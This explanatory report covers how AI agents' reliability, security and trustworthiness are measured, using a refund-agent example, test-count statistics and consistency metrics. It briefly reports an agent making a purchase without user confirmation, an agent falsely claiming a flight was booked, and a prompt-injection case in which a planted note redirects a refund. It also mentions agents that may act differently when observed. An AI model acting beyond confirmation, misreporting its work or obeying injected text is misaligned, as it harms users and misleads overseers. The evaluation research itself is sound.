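# Measuring whether autonomous AI systems are reliable, secure and trustworthy in real use

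## What reliability, security and trustworthiness mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It can read files, search databases, send messages or move money, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last one. A person sets the goal and approves few of the steps, or none. Companies now use agents to write software, research questions and deal with customers. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*, a research programme run with two universities, notes that no definition of an agent is generally accepted, and treats agency as a matter of degree.

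Uncertainty about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of AI agents is a barrier to adopting them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities, published it in July 2026. The document also reports "consistent gaps" between the abilities agents appear to have on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test tasks) and the real tasks they perform reliably.

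The document cites *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) for those gaps. The paper reports measurements of 15 models on two benchmarks alongside known failures in use. In one of those failures, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper is good evidence that benchmark scores leave something out, but weaker evidence of how large the gap between scores and real use is in any particular job, because its own measurements also come from benchmarks.

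### The thing under test

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds, with nobody checking its decisions before the money is sent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. A program passes the message to a language model, along with written instructions and a list of tools the model may call. The model requests an order lookup. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle repeats to check the customer's identity, consult the refund policy, issue the payment and send a confirmation message, until the model finishes or the program reaches a limit on steps.

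That program is the harness, which some authors call a "scaffold". It turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formally defines a harness as three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* selects what the model sees at each step, *U* carries out the model's actions and feeds back the results, and *T* determines when the run (one complete attempt at one task) is over. An agent is then the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness. Permissions also affect what an agent can do. If the payment tool rejects any refund above $100, that limit holds whatever the model does.

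Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The scores of six leading models in the standardised harness spanned only 4.9 points.

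Figures like these mostly come from single runs, but results also vary between runs of an unchanged agent. Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix real faults in software projects, and then repeated the runs. No harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, whether they switched harnesses or reran the same one. The clear differences between harnesses depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, whose replies it left unfinished when they hit a length limit. With another model, it led one of the other harnesses by 14 points.

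Other comparisons are also mixed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three harness settings on 36 AI research tasks and found the same ranking in each setting. The harness mainly affected the stability of the scores. A model's best score in three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, but one model's average over three attempts rose by 0.055 when it switched from the shared harness to its own. The average is the relevant figure for a shop that gets only one attempt at each refund.

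Liu and Han's experiment is better controlled, and it makes the general claim that harnesses matter more than models hard to defend. But it doesn't justify testing a model alone, because if the effect of a harness depends on the model inside it, only a test of the two together will show that effect.

Some failures also can't be attributed to any single component. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, even though each component seems to have worked when examined separately.

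### Three properties that come apart

An agent is reliable if it does the intended job repeatedly, under ordinary variation and faults, and if its failures are foreseeable and limited in harm. A high average success rate is not enough. Suppose two refund agents each get 95% of requests right. One fails only on orders paid for with gift cards, so the shop can send those orders to its staff. The other can fail on any order, so the shop would have to check every case. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and limit it to natural variation and accidental faults. Their definition excludes attacks and the question of whether the agent serves the right values.

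An agent is secure if it keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to subvert it. Trustworthiness is broader and means that the agent deserves to be relied on for a stated use. An agent can be reliable, secure or both and still not be trustworthy.

Suppose the refund agent correctly handles 9,999 of every 10,000 honest requests. A fraudster then types a fake note from head office into the "reason for return" box, telling the agent to refund a different card, and the agent does so. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads, to make it act against its user, is called prompt injection. The agent is reliable but insecure, and testing it on any number of honest requests would not have revealed the weakness.

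Another agent is secure but unreliable. It ignores every planted instruction and never reveals a customer's address, but on about one request in thirty it pays the postage twice or turns down a valid claim, with no pattern that anyone can find. Such mistakes can happen without an attacker. In one case that Pan and colleagues cite, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares during ordinary service.

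A third agent behaves consistently and resists attack, but the shop has instructed it to keep refunds to a minimum. Because it follows this instruction exactly, it politely refuses claims that the law obliges the shop to pay.

Computer science had a vocabulary for all three cases long before language models. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined terms meant to cover everything from a single logic gate to a network with human operators. By its definition, a service fails when it departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The third agent fails in the second way, though whether it fails at all depends on whose purpose counts, because the shop's owner may be getting exactly what they wanted while the customer is not. Anyone judging an agent's trustworthiness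 therefore has to specify what it is used for and who relies on it.

The same taxonomy explains the hijacked agent. An attack is a malicious external fault, and it does harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the attack in. The agent had this vulnerability even while it was handling honest requests. Avižienis and colleagues use "reliability" narrowly, to mean continuity of correct service, and use "safety" for the avoidance of catastrophic harm. Writers on agents now tend to include both in reliability. Avižienis and colleagues' umbrella term is "dependability", the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted".

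The word "justifiably" matters because trust itself is only accepted dependence. The acceptance may be explicit, as in a written contract, or it may be unthinking, or even unwilling if there is no alternative. When the shop stops checking refunds before payment, it trusts the agent more, although the agent has not changed. A customer with nobody else to write to trusts the agent unwillingly. Neither fact shows whether the agent deserves that trust. For the same reason, the number of companies that have adopted agents does not measure how trustworthy agents are.

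### The form of a trust claim

Avižienis and colleagues also define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This second definition is easier to test, and it requires a specification to state the acceptable frequency and severity for named classes of fault and a given environment of use. Drawing on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues similarly hold that a claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

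Together, these requirements mean that a trust claim must specify the system, its tasks and conditions, the maximum failure rate and severity, and the level of confidence that the system stays within those limits. The table gives an example for the refund agent, with illustrative figures. Here, a failure means paying the wrong person or the wrong amount, refusing a refund that is due, or telling a customer that money is on its way when it is not.

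| Part of the claim | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| System | One version of a model in one version of a harness, with tools to look up orders, read the refund policy, check identity, pay up to $100 and send confirmations |
| Tasks | Written refund requests for goods bought from the shop; staff handle everything else |
| Operating conditions | The shop's usual mix of customers and orders, including payment outages and attempted fraud |
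| Failure rate | At most 1 request in 1,000 |
| Severity | No failure costs more than $100 or exposes another customer's data |
| Confidence | 95% |

The first row is the easiest to neglect. Evidence about an agent applies only to the configuration that was tested, so if the shop accepts its supplier's new model overnight, its earlier results describe a system it no longer runs. Pan and colleagues recommend that the shop record every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects.

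The rate and the severity of failures need different kinds of evidence. Only running the agent can show that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. The payment tool enforces the $100 ceiling, so an engineer can check that limit by inspecting the software. The ceiling limits the loss from each failure but not the total. A fraudster who finds a trick that works could collect $100 many times, so the shop would also want a daily limit. It would also help to state the failure rate under attack separately from the rate for honest customers, because fraudsters repeat what succeeds and their attacks have no natural frequency to average over.

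In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish tools whose output a person reviews from agents that act unattended. They would require the agents to pass a reliability threshold before release. In high-stakes work without supervision, they think accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of the remaining failures stopped mattering. The lenient end of that range allows one failure in 1,000. They also report that incorrect charges remain a common failure among recent models, which is a concern for a shop about to let an agent handle its refunds.

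### Construct validity and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. A hypothetical grading scheme for a refund task, in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, shows how easily a score can fail to reflect what a shop wants to know about its refunds. Code checks that the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A language model then grades whether the replies are empathetic, clear and based on the shop's policy.

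An agent that refunded every customer who told a plausible lie could pass all the checks on the records. Only the policy item comes close to testing whether the customer was owed the money, and it grades the agent's reply rather than the payment. The scheme is a fair test of whether an agent completes the refund procedure, but it needs requests that the agent should refuse before it can adequately test whether the agent pays only the refunds that are due. Anthropic offers the scheme only to illustrate the range of possible checks, and elsewhere in the same guide it recommends balancing cases where an agent should act with cases where it should not.

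The guide gives two further examples. An agent may write that a flight "has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, so a grader that reads only the conversation measures only whether the agent claimed success. In the other example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a benchmark task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the scoring counted it as a failure.

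A test result has external validity if it also holds in the conditions of use. Suppose the shop has repaired its grading and runs 5,000 test requests. Each is a tidy paragraph about one item, written by a second language model that plays the customer. Real customers send photographs, confuse two orders and contradict themselves in the third message. They ask to "end my plan" where the test had "cancel my subscription", and Rabanser and colleagues give this change of wording as one an agent should be able to handle. In January the returns pile up and the payment service times out. The score may be correct for the 5,000 requests but a poor predictor of how the agent performs in January. Running another 5,000 of the same kind would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of performance on test requests.

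The Singapore Consensus reports a gap between tested and real performance. This gap could come from poor grading or from test tasks and conditions that do not represent real use, so evaluators would need to improve the grading in the first case and change the tasks and conditions in the second. The Consensus recommends that evaluators record the system version, the environment, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk, so that an outsider can at least see which defect to look for.

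Each kind of evidence supports some parts of a trust claim and leaves others open. Statistical theory gives the confidence that a given number of runs can justify. Repeated and varied laboratory tests help estimate the failure rate under ordinary variation, and samples of real work help show whether the tests use the right tasks. Audits of tests establish whether the failures graders counted were real. Attack testing covers hostile operating conditions, and tests of conduct under observation help show whether an agent behaves the same when nothing suggests it is being tested. Field trials expose agents to real conditions in combination, and records of systems in use show the rate and severity of failures across far more requests than a laboratory can run.

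## What a given number of trials can prove

The refund agent's trust claim allowed at most one failure in 1,000 requests, at 95% confidence. The shop can support that claim with the fewest test runs if the agent never fails during the test.

### The bound for failure-free testing

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on one request. Assume that *p* is the same on every run and that no run affects another. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A poor agent can get through a short test by luck, so the tester looks for the failure rate at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

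(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many runs the rule requires and the larger number needed if the test plan allows one failure.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure |
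|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The 95% means that an agent that really fails 1% of the time would pass a 300-run test only about once in 20 attempts. Whether an agent that has passed is likely to be good also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

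Good agents can also fail this test. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. To have a good chance of passing, a supplier therefore needs an agent whose failure rate is well below the one claimed.

The 5% error rate holds only if the shop set the rule for stopping before testing began, rather than continuing after a failure until the figures looked acceptable. If the shop repairs the agent after a failure, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one.

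### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. On average, testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and testing ten thousand copies in parallel until one failed would take 114 years.

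Fixing faults during testing does not close a gap of that size, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the system's estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

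They also showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing has a *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) chance of surviving a further time *t*. It therefore has an even chance of running for another *t₀*. Roughly the same formula applies to counts of runs. A shop that has seen 3,000 tests without a failure, and expects 3,000 requests a month, has about an even chance of a first month without a failure. An observer who claims a median of a million hours to failure after a thousand-hour test must, in effect, have believed the claim before the test began.

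The best-known later version of the calculation concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

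Estimating the death rate to within 20% is harder and would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reported crashes are much more common than deaths, so 1.6 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human crash rate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) observes that the RAND report reaches the same conclusion as the 1993 papers without citing either of them, and finds nothing dated in its calculations.

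Unlike an aircraft or a car, an agent that handles refunds can be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli allow for this exception. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be shown to meet their one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days. Money is more likely than time to limit an agent's testing. At ten cents a run, the 3,000 runs for the shop's claim would cost $300, and testing a one-in-a-million claim would cost $300,000.

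A test for rare failures needs a grader whose own errors are even rarer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the testing equipment and the "oracle" then become more important. The oracle is whatever decides if an output was right, which for an agent is often a model grader (a language model that scores another system's work). If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. If it instead wrongly fails one good refund in 1,000, a perfect agent has a 95% chance of at least one recorded failure in 3,000 runs.

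The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system, the evidence available and how much failure-free operation the tester can observe. Littlewood and Strigini set no fixed limit below which a claimed failure probability isn't credible, and they also object to the common misreading that they did. Others have cited their work for such a limit, often one in 10,000 or 100,000.

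### What an average hides: pass@k and pass^k

So far we have assumed that *p* is the same for every request. In practice some tasks are harder than others, and two agents with the same average *p* can behave very differently.

Two agents can both succeed on 90% of runs in different ways. A steady agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while a split agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Two measures distinguish them: pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed.

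| | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.90 | above 0.9999 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |
| Split agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Pass@k suits work where someone can check each attempt and keep the best, such as writing a program that has a complete set of tests. A shop cannot send eight refunds and keep the right one, so pass@8 would overstate the steady agent's reliability. Pass^8 is more relevant, but it measures repeated attempts at a single task. If eight different customers make randomly chosen requests, the chance that all eight get the right result is 0.43 with either agent. The split agent's advantage is that its failures are predictable, like those of the agent that failed only on gift-card orders.

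Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several open-weight coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs. One, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the repairs on average and had a pass^5 of 15.5%. Its pass^5 would have been about 0.5% if it had had the same chance on every repair, and 34.4% if it had always solved some repairs and never solved the rest.

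To estimate pass^k from *m* runs of a task with *c* successes, Bjarnason and colleagues count the ways of choosing *k* runs and take the share that contains only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

They then average over tasks. With nine successes in ten runs, only 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight runs exclude the failed run, so the task contributes 0.2. A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives 0.43 for the same task. This method overstates consistency on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks, uses the simpler method for its pass^20 scores, so they are not directly comparable with scores from the counting formula.

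### How errors compound over many steps

A single run can also involve many steps, each with its own chance of error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the run needs every step to be right, the chance of success after *s* steps is 0.99ˢ, which falls to one half at 69 steps. For a 69-step run to succeed 99% of the time, the agent could make an error on only about one step in 6,900.

This calculation explains why an agent that looks dependable on short tasks may be of little use on long ones. But it makes three assumptions that are doubtful for agents: that they can't recover from an error, that steps fail independently, and that the error rate never changes.

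An agent's ability to notice and correct its mistakes can matter as much as its ability to avoid them. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step corrects nine in ten of its errors, one lasting error remains per 1,000 steps, and its chance of finishing a 69-step run rises from 50% to 93%.

Errors may also come in groups. An agent that reads the wrong order number may get the next nine steps wrong too. Those ten errors spoil only one run, whereas ten independent errors could have spoiled ten. If the tester computed the 1% by averaging over all steps, the simple formula will therefore underestimate how often runs succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that small early differences led to different strategies, which could make errors dependent in this way.

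However, a review of 27 papers, described in a newsletter from the company TinyFish, suggests that agents seldom recover from an early mistake and that long runs therefore do worse than the formula predicts. The newsletter acknowledges that the review proposes this mechanism but does not measure it. An inability to recover would only make the formula's first assumption true. For long runs to do worse than the formula predicts, the error rate would also have to rise during the run. Testing complete runs of the length the job requires is safer than multiplying up from single steps.

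The same caution applies to using one agent to check another. If each errs on 1% of refunds and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one refund in 10,000. Now suppose that 98% of refunds are easy and neither agent gets them wrong, while each has a 50% chance of error on the other 2%. Each still errs on 1% overall, but both are wrong on one refund in 200. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about programs written by separate teams, and Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

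### Why 500 runs may be worth 91

Variation in difficulty between tasks also affects how much a test can prove. Ten runs of one refund request show a good deal about how the system handles that request, but much less about how it handles refunds in general. Statisticians call results clustered when they come in groups like this, with several runs of the same task.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, the variance of the average score is

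(*τ*² + *w*/*N*) / *M*

Here *τ*² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and *w* is the variance of a single run around its task's true rate, averaged over tasks. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs per task shrinks only the *w* term.

In terms of correlation, the same result is that *N* runs of each task inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, compared with the same number of independent runs, where *r* is the correlation between two runs of one task. With 50 tasks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 500 runs give the same precision as 500/5.5, or about 91, independent runs. At an average score of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. A tester who ignored the clustering would report 2.6. Running each task a thousand times would hardly help, because 50 tasks with this correlation can never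 give more precision than 100 independent runs.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The DeepSWE-preview agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the whole benchmark, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. *One Success Isn't Reliability* accounts for clustering in its margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 runs of each task together.

Clustering is most dangerous when the test records no failures, because the tester then cannot tell whether failures cluster. Suppose the shop's 300 clean runs consist of 30 requests run ten times each. Applied to all 300 runs, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1%. But if failures are confined to certain kinds of request, as with the split agent, the repeats add no evidence, and the 30 clean requests support only a rate below 10%. A cautious tester therefore calculates the limit from the number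 of requests rather than the number of runs.

### The items on the test and the population behind them

Repeated runs are what a tester needs when the question is only about the tasks in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-3, separates this target from a broader one. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential items similar to them. The best estimate may be the same for both, but the estimate of generalized accuracy has additional uncertainty from the choice of test items.

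The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions.

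Even benchmark accuracy needs more than one run to measure. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times under identical conditions, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Scores still varied when the models' temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. A gain of two or three points between single runs may therefore be only noise. A shop that wants to know how an agent will perform with next month's customers needs to estimate generalized accuracy, and the choice of test items makes that estimate more uncertain.

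Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a technique long used in other fields. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the odds of a correct answer. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread along with the abilities. The method uses results from all the models to estimate each question's difficulty, so it can give narrower margins of error from the same data.

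It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's trial on 22 language models, two sets of reasoning questions both had average scores of about 83%, but the averages didn't show that the scores varied for different reasons. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, their scores differed less between questions, but their answers to the same question varied more.

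The narrower margins depend on the added assumptions. Analysts can check some of these against the data, which NIST counts as an advantage because a poor fit may reveal a faulty question. But the trial used question-and-answer benchmarks with many wrong answers. For an agent that almost never fails, a test would provide little information about the hardest tasks, so the results would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

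### Ways to go beyond the bound

The rule of three does not account for what the tester knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis combines that knowledge with the results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could honestly supply one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem with an approach known as conservative Bayesian inference. An expert states only a partial belief, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

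For the refund agent, the expert might be confident to degree *θ* that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and have no view on how the remaining probability is spread. The least favourable prior puts *θ* at exactly 1 in 10,000 and everything else just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is at least

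*θ*(0.9999)ⁿ / [*θ*(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(0.999)ⁿ]

If *θ* is 90%, the shop needs about 830 clean runs to reach 95% confidence, instead of the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. If *θ* is only 50%, it needs about 3,270. So the method reduces testing only if the shop already has good reason to be confident.

That reason is hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose last *n* products all met their target. If we knew nothing about the developer beforehand, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successful versions of the refund agent would justify a *θ* of 6/7, or 86%, and reduce the test to about 1,280 runs. But showing that even one earlier version failed less than once in 10,000 requests takes 30,000 requests without a failure. The new version must also resemble the old ones in whatever made them reliable, and the shop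 has little basis for assuming that when a supplier has replaced the underlying model.

Another approach gets more information from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a given query produces a bad response, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did so on a single try. A query that has never produced a failure may still have a 0.1% chance of doing so, and such small probabilities can help estimate the risk from worse queries that the test did not include.

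Their method converts each query's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest values tend under fairly general conditions towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line from the worst query in 1,000 gives a forecast for the worst in 100,000.

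Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low in 72%. Such forecasts can help decide whether a danger deserves attention, but a factor of ten is the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring these forecasts that lets the evaluator penalise underestimates, which miss real failures, more heavily than overestimates, which waste effort.

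Importance sampling makes failures more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws responses from an unsafe version of a model and weights each one by how much more or less likely the real model is to produce it. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no failures. The estimate will be poor if the real model fails in ways the unsafe one rarely does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not use a second model. It samples from the original and periodically shifts effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure.

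These methods estimate what a language model will write, and most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues read the probability of a particular text directly from the model. A tester cannot do the same for the probability that a refund will go wrong after a dozen calls to a database and a payment service. The tester would have to repeat whole runs, or save and restore the state of every tool in order to branch from the middle of one.

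### What no sample size repairs

All these calculations assume that the test samples its tasks from those the system meets in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates for one rare behaviour, extreme consumption of computing resources, varied substantially with the mix of prompts. Ordinary scores also depend on the mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The same agent averages 35% if the first task makes up three quarters of the work, and 65% if the second does.

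A test for rare failures can mislead if it omits even a small share of real conditions. Suppose 5% of the shop's January requests arrive while the payment service is down, and the agent mishandles one in ten of those. That alone produces a failure rate of 1 in 200, five times the permitted rate. If the test never included an outage, a million clean runs would not have revealed the problem. There is also no reliable way to correct for the difference between test and real conditions afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on a system well enough to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other.

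Conditions can also change after a sound test. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble past ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. An agent that keeps a memory between runs changes through use, so by its thousandth customer it may differ from the system that was tested.

Frequent updates limit what even a perfect record can show. If the supplier replaces the model every month and the shop handles 3,000 requests a month, no version handles more than 3,000 live requests. A month without failures would then support the claim of 1 in 1,000 only on the day that version was withdrawn. The shop could extend the claim to the next version only if it had independent grounds for believing that version would behave the same way.

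## Laboratory tests that repeat and vary the same task

A refund agent may pay a claim on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. The cause could be chance, different wording from the customer or a database that timed out. A shop's records seldom show which, but researchers can find out in a laboratory by running the same task repeatedly and then changing one thing at a time. Rabanser and colleagues did this with agents built on 15 models and presented the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

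Rabanser and colleagues group their twelve metrics under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. They chose the metrics before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The agents attempted tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps to reach a short answer. Rabanser and colleagues used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and succeeds if the database ends in the right state. They used 26 of these 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times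 unchanged, using one harness for each benchmark, and then again under altered conditions.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. If a share *p* of the runs succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task the agent solves 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64, and one it solves half the time scores 0. A task it always fails scores 1, because the metric measures repeatability rather than skill.

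Testing an agent only five times per task tends to overstate its consistency. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would sometimes get five matching results by luck, so its average score would be about 0.2 rather than 0. A measured score of 0.60 corresponds to a true value of about 0.50.

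Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, explains a mistake in an earlier version of the formula. A task scored zero if any of its runs disagreed, so the result was the share of tasks with unanimous runs. Four outside readers noticed the error. The team announced its first range for outcome consistency, 30% to 75%, before the correction. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

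On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. After adjusting for the five runs, that is about what an agent would score if its chance of success on each question were either 85% or 15%. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, tied for the highest consistency score, 0.84, because it failed so regularly.

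That result shows a weakness in the metric, which Rabanser and colleagues intend to be independent of accuracy. An agent with average accuracy *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy and zero at 50%. The researchers also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Some of the difference may instead come from small models failing the same tasks every time.

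Two further metrics compare the actions in each pair of runs. One compares the mix of action types using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The other compares the sequence of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Each score is 1 minus the average distance. Suppose the refund agent takes five different actions, then swaps two of them on its next run, checking the customer's identity before looking up the order. The mix is the same, so the pair scores 1 for mix. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the pair scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for sequence.

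On GAIA, all 15 agents scored higher for repeating the same mix of actions across runs than for repeating the same order. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the gap is built into the metrics, though, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. The order metric also treats all swaps alike. It makes little difference whether an agent checks a customer's identity before or after looking up their purchase, but a shop would care a great deal if the agent paid the customer before checking their identity.

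The fourth consistency metric covers resources such as cost, time and the number of calls. The tester divides each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, averages these ratios and raises *e* to the negative of that average. An average ratio of 0.25 gives a score of 0.78, and an average ratio of 1 gives 0.37. Scores were noticeably lower on GAIA than on τ-bench, because an agent searching the open web may need few or many steps to answer the same question.

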